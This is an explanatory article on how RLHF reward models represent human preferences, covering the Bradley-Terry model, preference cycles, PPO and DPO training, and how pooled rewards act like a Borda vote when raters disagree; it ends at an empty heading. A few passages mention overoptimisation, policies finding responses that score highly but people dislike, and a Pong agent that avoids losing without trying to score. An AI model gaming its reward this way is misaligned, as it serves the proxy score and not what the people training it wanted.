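# Representing human preferences with learned reward models, and what happens when each person gives little feedback

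## What does it mean to represent a person's preferences as a hidden reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People compare two outputs and choose the one they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns from many such choices to give any output a number, its reward. Developers then train the AI system, called the policy, to produce outputs with high rewards. Developers used this kind of training for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

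In the standard method, a developer collects thousands of comparisons from many people, called raters, and fits one reward to all of them. A newer aim is to fit a separate reward to each person, who may supply only a handful of comparisons. Both approaches assume that a person's choices depend on a quantity, called the latent reward, that nobody observes but that can be estimated from those choices.

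### Why the reward has to be learned

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to earn higher rewards. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

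A formula for a good answer to a question is even harder to write. A programmer who rewarded length or polite phrases would get long or polite answers, which may not be good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list safety, tone and creativity among the qualities for which no single response is correct. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side. No test can determine which poem is better, though most readers will prefer one.

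People could convey their preferences by writing an ideal answer, but this is slow, and it fails when they can recognise a good result but not produce one. For example, people can tell whether a simulated one-legged robot did a backflip, but few could steer it through one. They could also score each output, say from 1 to 10, but one rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and a single rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

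Reward models are usually learned from pairwise comparisons, which record which of two outputs a person preferred for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The rater prefers the second answer. The comparison does not record whether the rater chose it for the name or the caveat, or how much better it was.

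### A century of hidden quantities

We can still infer the strength of a preference from how often choices go each way. The idea comes from psychology, where Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each thing a person judges produces an inner impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks the thing with the stronger impression at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their statistical model for paired comparisons in 1952, although *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits Ernst Zermelo with the same rule in 1929. Duncan Luce derived choice probabilities of this form from an axiom in 1959, and by 1974 Daniel McFadden had made hidden utilities a practical tool in economics. The Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences treats the work of Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce, and McFadden as foundations of current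 methods.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. They describe the estimated reward as a "latent factor" that explains the human's judgments, and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. While Bradley and Terry's method gives a score to each item on a fixed list, a neural network computes the score from the item's content, so it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

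### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $r(x, A)$ for the latent reward of response A to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 0.73, so a rater picks A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

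Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain where the curve comes from in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each time a person compares two responses, a new random amount is added to each response's true reward, and the person picks the response with the higher total. If the random amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two of them follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula above.

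The method needs the random additions to measure how strongly a person prefers one response to another. Without them, a person who preferred A would choose it every time, whether its reward was higher by 0.1 or by 10, and the comparisons would give only the order of the responses. The size of the random additions also sets the unit of measurement. If a person's rewards and random additions both doubled, every choice probability would stay the same. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences and large random additions from a person with mild preferences and small ones.

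If we add 100 to both rewards in the example, they become 101.2 and 100.2, but the difference is still 1 and the rater still picks A 73% of the time. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two cases. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences in reward are identifiable here. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero.

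The shift can differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. One could add 100 to all the rewards for a question about tax and subtract 50 from all those for a request for a poem, and the predictions would stay the same. The comparisons therefore give no support for treating a response to one prompt as better than a response to another because its reward is higher. A reward of zero doesn't mean "acceptable" either, since a pair of excellent answers and a pair of dreadful ones can both have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2.

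Under this model, comparisons let us predict preferences for pairs that nobody has judged. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's, and a rater should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Inferences like this one are a large part of why the method needs fewer comparisons, but they also account for much of its risk of error.

### What the representation assumes

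To treat choices as evidence of one hidden reward is to assume four things about them:

- One number can stand for everything that matters about a response.
- A person's preferences are stable, and they are transitive: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- How often a person's choices waver depends only on the gap between the two rewards.
- All raters share the same reward.

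Even if each rater is perfectly consistent, disagreement between raters can violate the last of these. A single person's preferences can violate the others.

The reward is a single number, so it has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and anything else that influenced the rater. Economics has a well-known justification for this. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy a few conditions, including transitivity. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and have many dimensions. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are also derived from choices between gambles, whereas Bradley–Terry rewards are derived from how consistently a person chooses one option over another. Training a policy to maximise its average reward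 treats Bradley–Terry rewards as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and ordinary comparisons never test whether this is justified.

Under the plain formula, a reward gap of 10 makes a mistake almost impossible. But real raters sometimes misread or misclick, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted chance of picking the better option at 95%.

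Asking people the same question again gives better evidence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when their own fitted scores for the two patients were close, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But answers were also less stable among people who weighed more factors and people who took longer to decide, even after the analysis allowed for closeness, so closeness explains only part of the inconsistency. The percentages may not carry over to choices between chatbot answers, which are a very different task.

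### Preferences that depend on the question

A more radical criticism is that often there is no stable preference to find. Psychologists have collected evidence for this since the 1960s, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RLHF. People choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate". They may also pick A over B, then value B more highly when asked to put a number on each. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a latent reward, which should be the same however one asks about it.

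Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in existing feedback data. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, 16.7% of the paired ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. Both findings come from scores, though, and comparisons were originally preferred because it is difficult to score consistently. The greeting is also an extreme case, with little to have a preference about.

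Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifty people choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. They did not notice in 91% of those trials, and many went on to praise the rejected response. This is good evidence that people poorly remember what they chose and why, but weaker evidence that their choices were arbitrary, since a person who misses the swap can still make the same choice again when shown both responses.

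Ghafouri and colleagues grant that preferences are probably stable where one response is clearly better. They also accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts can count as having a weak preference for A, which is a reward gap of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry model. But they object that the model cannot distinguish this person from one who has no view and answers anyway, or from one who reacts to the wording. Similarly, an even split produces a fitted reward gap of zero whether the two answers are equally good, the rater does not care, or half the raters saw a different layout.

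### Preferences that go in circles

Transitivity can fail even if nobody ever changes their answers. Suppose people prefer response A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. Dong and colleagues use this case to show that no set of rewards can represent some preferences. A two-in-three preference requires a reward gap of about 0.69. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must add up to zero because the path ends where it began, but here they would have to add up to 2.08. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, although people prefer one response to the other two to one.

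A hidden reward can also fail to represent preferences in subtler ways. Any model that adds independent noise from the same distribution to hidden scores implies strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, they must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this rule on the choices of seven language models. Nearly every set of choices broke the rule by more than chance allows, and a mixture of several orderings, each internally consistent, often fitted the choices better than one noisy ordering did. A person who judges sometimes by accuracy and sometimes by warmth could produce the same pattern, but the experiment tested only language models, so it doesn't show that people do.

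Researchers have long disputed whether individual people have circular preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) trace the dispute to the psychologist Amos Tversky's work in 1969 and do not settle it. They add that a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members does, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that this can happen with only three raters.

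### Doing without a single number

Munos and colleagues do not use a reward. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses together and returns the chance that a person prefers one to the other, so it can represent preferences that run in a circle. With no reward to maximise, they look for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each move a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) represents the comparisons as a weighted network of responses and moves step by step from a current answer towards alternatives that people prefer.

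Judging every pair separately takes more computation as the number of responses grows. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation with a general preference model, which gives each response a vector, a short list of numbers, instead of a single number. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow on a flat surface, and the preference between two responses depends on the angle from one arrow to the other. If three responses have arrows of length 1 spaced equally around a circle, each is preferred to the next about 70% of the time, and the last is preferred to the first at the same rate. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which one coordinate is the same for every response.

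Zhang and colleagues constructed circular preferences from a dataset of rated responses. Their model predicted 100% of these choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that circular preferences are common. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry model when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, and 1.3 points higher with 8 billion.

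*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller difference between the two approaches. It tested both on the newer RewardBench 2, along with a hybrid that adds a component for circular preferences to an ordinary reward. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10%, the best general preference model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95%. These scores may understate what the general preference and hybrid models can do, because the benchmark tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, and circular preferences have little effect on that task. Still, on the kind of data developers ordinarily use, representing preferences with a single number per response seems to lose very little.

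None of these alternatives accounts for framing. A preference model that takes in two responses has no more information than a reward model about the wording, the layout or the rater's mood. Allowing for circular preferences is also a disadvantage when data are scarce. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs. A single reward determines all 45 preference probabilities from nine differences, because it assumes that the responses can be ranked on one scale. A model without that assumption may have to learn each pair separately. That may be feasible with thousands of comparisons, but when one person has made only ten, the assumption of a single hidden reward substitutes for much of the missing data.

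## How is a reward model trained and used to shape an AI system?

Training a policy takes far more judgments than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People made 5,000 choices between continuations, and a reward model fitted to those choices scored the 2 million continuations the language model wrote during training.

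Developers of language models usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate answers people have written. They then collect comparisons, train the reward model and use it to train the policy, often repeating these steps.

### Fitting the network to the comparisons

To collect comparisons, a developer has the current model write several responses to each of a set of prompts and asks raters which they prefer. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, because scoring text requires understanding it. The last layer of a language model turns an internal summary of the text into probabilities for the next word. The developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number. In a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the summary is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer multiplies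 each by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting only this layer would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the summaries of the two responses. In practice, training also adjusts the rest of the network.

The network learns by reducing a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

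Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected (the loser). The network's parameters are $\theta$, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward it computes for response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons. The part inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the rater made, so minimizing the loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

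Suppose the network gives the winner a reward 1 higher than the loser's. It then assigns the rater's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the loser's reward is 1 higher, the loss is 1.31. Each training step raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's, in proportion to the probability the network gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last, so the network changes more when it gets a choice wrong. If two raters disagree about a pair, their effects cancel out when the two rewards are equal.

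If nobody contradicts a comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens, without limit. The network can therefore become very confident from one person's single choice. Ziegler and colleagues guarded against this kind of overfitting by training on each comparison only once. Christiano and colleagues set some comparisons aside and penalised large parameters just enough to keep the loss on those comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

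### Training the policy on the predicted reward

The policy now learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, but with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. It maximises

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the corresponding probability for the starting model, which stays fixed. The average is over prompts from a collection $\rho$ and responses that the policy writes. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the starting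 model's.

For example, the starting model might write a particular response once in 1,000 attempts and the policy once in 10. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, and a response with a reward of 2 counts as 1.54.

Most early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and another network predicts the scores. PPO makes responses that score above the prediction more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the probabilities. This takes a lot of compute, as Liu and colleagues note, because the policy has to keep generating new responses throughout training.

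According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty preserves variety in the policy's answers and keeps them similar to the text that raters compared, where the reward model is most likely to be right. Further from that text, the policy can find responses that score well but that people dislike, a problem called overoptimisation. In their experiments, raters judged only the style of a continuation, while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

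The policy that maximises $J$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The formula shows how strongly training can amplify a preference. Suppose that raters choose A over B 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1, and that the starting model writes each equally often. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy by this objective writes A about 22,000 times for every time it writes B, even though more than a quarter of the choices went to B. The figure is less outlandish than it looks, since a 200-word response gets there with a relative gain of about 5% per word. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes in this direction.

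### Going back for more comparisons

As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones raters compared, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The remedy is to collect comparisons of the new responses and retrain the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons improves the policy. For summarising Reddit posts, they retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy improved. Raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had been trained only on comparisons of the original model's summaries. In the style tasks, fresh comparisons made no visible difference, and neither did collecting 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000. A simple preference that the starting model can nearly satisfy seems to need only one modest round of feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*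 (2026), a textbook-style overview, commercial developers usually keep updating both the comparisons and the reward model.

### One narrow task at a time

Christiano and colleagues developed this procedure in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari video games. Raters watched pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and took 3 to 5 seconds to pick the better one. The reward of a clip was the sum of the rewards of its moments. While the policy trained, raters compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model learned from their answers.

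They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged the results. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show raters, picking those on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was a rough way to select useful comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

On eight robot tasks, a system trained on 700 human comparisons per task, without seeing the true score, got results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with that score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the racing game Enduro, the system beat a comparable one trained on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game gives points only for overtaking. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, perhaps because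 short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to drive alongside the other cars from about 1,300.

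When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies never ended.

In each of these experiments, the feedback served one narrow task. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task before comparing any clips, so when two of them disagreed, one had probably made a mistake. For the backflip and the other new behaviours, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted. Each resulting reward was useful only for its own task. The experiments are therefore good evidence that one person can convey one goal in an hour, but they offer little guidance on conveying someone's preferences about every question they might ask a chatbot.

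### One reward for every request

Early language-model experiments were also narrow, but they showed how much a reward depends on how raters work. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human judgments of summaries, and their policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. Copied sentences are likely to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. On one summary task with four options, the researchers chose the same option as the hired raters only 46% of the time, while they agreed with each other about 60% of the time.

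OpenAI applied the method to requests of almost any kind in InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers.

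For each prompt, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 responses. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the data held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. If only one contractor ranked each prompt, the contractors averaged over 800 rankings each. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from a prompt at once fixed this. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even though the largest policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models needed more compute and could be unstable in training.

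Ouyang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty, as above. Their main version also added a term that rewarded the policy for predicting pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had made it worse at some standard language tests. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3.

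Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To test whether the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group.

Disagreement between raters limits the accuracy of any pooled reward model, so 72.4% is better than it sounds. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement of 72.6% would cap accuracy at about 73%. If a majority of the same size favoured one response in every pair, the cap would be about 84%. Assuming that the agreement figure describes similar pairs, InstructGPT's reward model was between less than 1 point and about 11 points below the best possible accuracy for a model that does not know who is choosing.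 Exceeding the cap would require information about the rater.

The drop of less than three points for unseen raters suggests that the model mostly learned preferences the contractors shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. OpenAI also hired contractors who had not taken the test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, though they came from the same suppliers. None of the contractors had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

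### Leaving out the separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) begins with the formula for the best policy given above. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the logarithm of a ratio: the best policy's probability of writing the response, divided by the starting model's. In other words, one can read the reward of a response from how much more likely training has made it. The last term is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write $g_\phi$ for the same logarithm computed with the policy in training. Putting the difference into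 the cross-entropy loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\phi(x,y_w) - g_\phi(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

A language model can compute the probabilities in $g_\phi$ for any given text. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Training uses no reinforcement learning, and the policy does not have to generate any responses.

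Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO is much simpler to run, but it still uses the Bradley-Terry model and all its assumptions, including a single reward for all raters.

DPO's drawback is that its basic form learns only from the pairs already collected, whereas a separate reward model can score new responses that the policy writes after rating has ended. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that a separate reward model can be the better choice when data are scarce or the preference model is somewhat wrong. A separate reward model is therefore the more natural starting point for learning from a few comparisons per person.

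### Where learned rewards stand now

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can use verifiable rewards, which a computer assigns by checking an answer against a known solution or running the code on tests. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly use rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good response. An AI judge checks the response against each criterion and combines the results into one number. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage in the development of language models.

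Developers can also have an AI judge choose between two responses instead of a human rater. This costs little, but the policy may pick up the judge's biases. Rubrics have a similar weakness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward is only as good as the judge that applies the rubric. Rubrics are attractive because people can read them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) still calls RLHF the dominant approach to aligning language models with human preferences, but objects that a single number doesn't explain the score or capture the many aspects of a good response.

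*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which details the chip company NVIDIA's training methods, describes a newer type of learned reward model called a generative reward model. It is a language model with 235 billion parameters that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning on public preference data and some synthetic safety data. The model lost one point for each point of difference between its scores and those in the data, and ten points for breaking the required format.

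This design differs from the Bradley-Terry model because the network learns to reproduce scores and rankings directly, rather than inferring a reward from how often raters prefer one response to another. It still gives one answer for everyone. When raters score similar responses differently, predicting the median score loses the fewest points on average. NVIDIA chose this design because earlier studies had found that generative reward models work better on unfamiliar responses and are harder for a policy to exploit.

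Comparing responses takes a lot of compute when the judge is so large. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs. NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each only with its neighbours, which reduced the number of pairs to 16. It also presented each response in both positions, because the order can affect the judgment. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which used the same kind of reward model, returned to comparing every pair to get a more reliable signal.

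Human feedback has a limited role in NVIDIA's later models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning and places RLHF at the end, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. With the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also released the generative reward model it had used. By October 2026, NVIDIA was using a system that sent each response to either an automatic checker or a reward model, depending on the task (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). NVIDIA then trained several specialist models, including an "alignment teacher" that learned mainly through RLHF, with newly collected preference data. Its reward was the average of scores on separate rubric criteria, so the learned reward model and the rubric were now parts of one system. When NVIDIA combined the specialists into one model, the alignment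 teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

For tasks that a program cannot easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaces the conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, with the policy itself. The policy evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its evaluations and its answers. DeepSeek reports better performance from this method with only a small set of human annotations. However, the reward then depends more on the policy's own evaluations and less on human judgment.

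*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, still uses the older design in an RLHF stage, with a ready-made Bradley-Terry reward model of 8 billion parameters. This stage takes prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences but does not use the preferences, and it adds no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* describes the reward model's scores as unbounded and noisy, and notes that a higher score does not always mean a better response. On one dataset of human comparisons, the model gave high scores to both the preferred and the rejected responses.

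These recipes come from developers who release their models openly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may work differently. These open developers still use learned rewards mainly for tasks where no program can check the answer, which are also the tasks where people are most likely to disagree. NVIDIA's generative reward model receives the conversation so far, the latest request and two responses, but not whose preferences it should predict.

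## What does one reward model learn when people disagree?

A pooled reward model gives a response the same score no matter who is asking. When two raters make opposite choices about the same pair, training has to settle the disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how it does so.

Hidden context is anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is an obvious example. Another is the instruction the rater was following, since some datasets mix choices of the more helpful response with choices of the more harmless one. Hidden context also includes a single person's momentary errors.

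### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users, most of whom come from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly, while low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

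Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of reward from seeing the grant information, while the other 20% gain 20 units. The average change is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$$

so a chatbot that maximised average reward would mention the grant. Suppose also that students always pick the answer that is better for them. Then 20% of comparisons favour the answer with the grant information, and the Bradley-Terry rewards that fit this best satisfy

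$$r(\text{grant}) - r(\text{no grant}) = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

The fitted difference is negative even though the average is positive. If the grant were worth 2,000 units to low-income students, they would make the same choices, so the fit would not change. Policy training then magnifies the fitted difference. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the best policy leaves out the grant about a million times for every answer that mentions it.

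Real people don't always choose the answer they prefer, which helps a little. If students choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, those who lose 1 unit from the grant answer still pick it 27% of the time, and those who gain 20 pick it almost always. The grant answer then wins about 42% of comparisons, and the fitted difference shrinks to −0.34, which still has the opposite sign to the average difference.

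### Reward learning as an election

With two options, the pooled reward favours whichever one wins more comparisons. For larger sets, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response $y$ is its average chance of winning against the responses $z$ in the comparison data:

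$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The proof is short. When the loss is as low as it can go, raising or lowering the reward of any one response no longer helps. For each response this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is its actual win rate. The left side always rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

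A Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which each person always picks the response they value more:

| Response | Reward for 60% of people | Reward for 30% | Reward for 10% | Average reward | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

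Most people prefer A to B, most prefer A to C, and A has by far the highest average reward. But the pooled reward ranks B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to C.

The winner also depends on which other responses are in the data. If we add two paraphrases of B to the table, and people choose between paraphrases at random, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins only 57.5%, because a smaller share of its comparisons are against C. A now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways. One remedy they describe gives less weight to responses that have many near-duplicates, but a developer must then decide how similar two responses have to be to count as near-duplicates.

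Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also follows the Borda count, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. To see how often the choice of responses matters, they estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and used them to calculate Borda counts. For 306 questions (20%), they could change the ranking by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 they could change the top option. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons. However, these were calculated preferences about survey options, and for the other 80% of questions the ranking stayed the same however they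 sampled.

The Borda theorem also assumes that the model can give every response whatever score fits best. A real network computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this constraint, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

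### When the pooled reward matches the average

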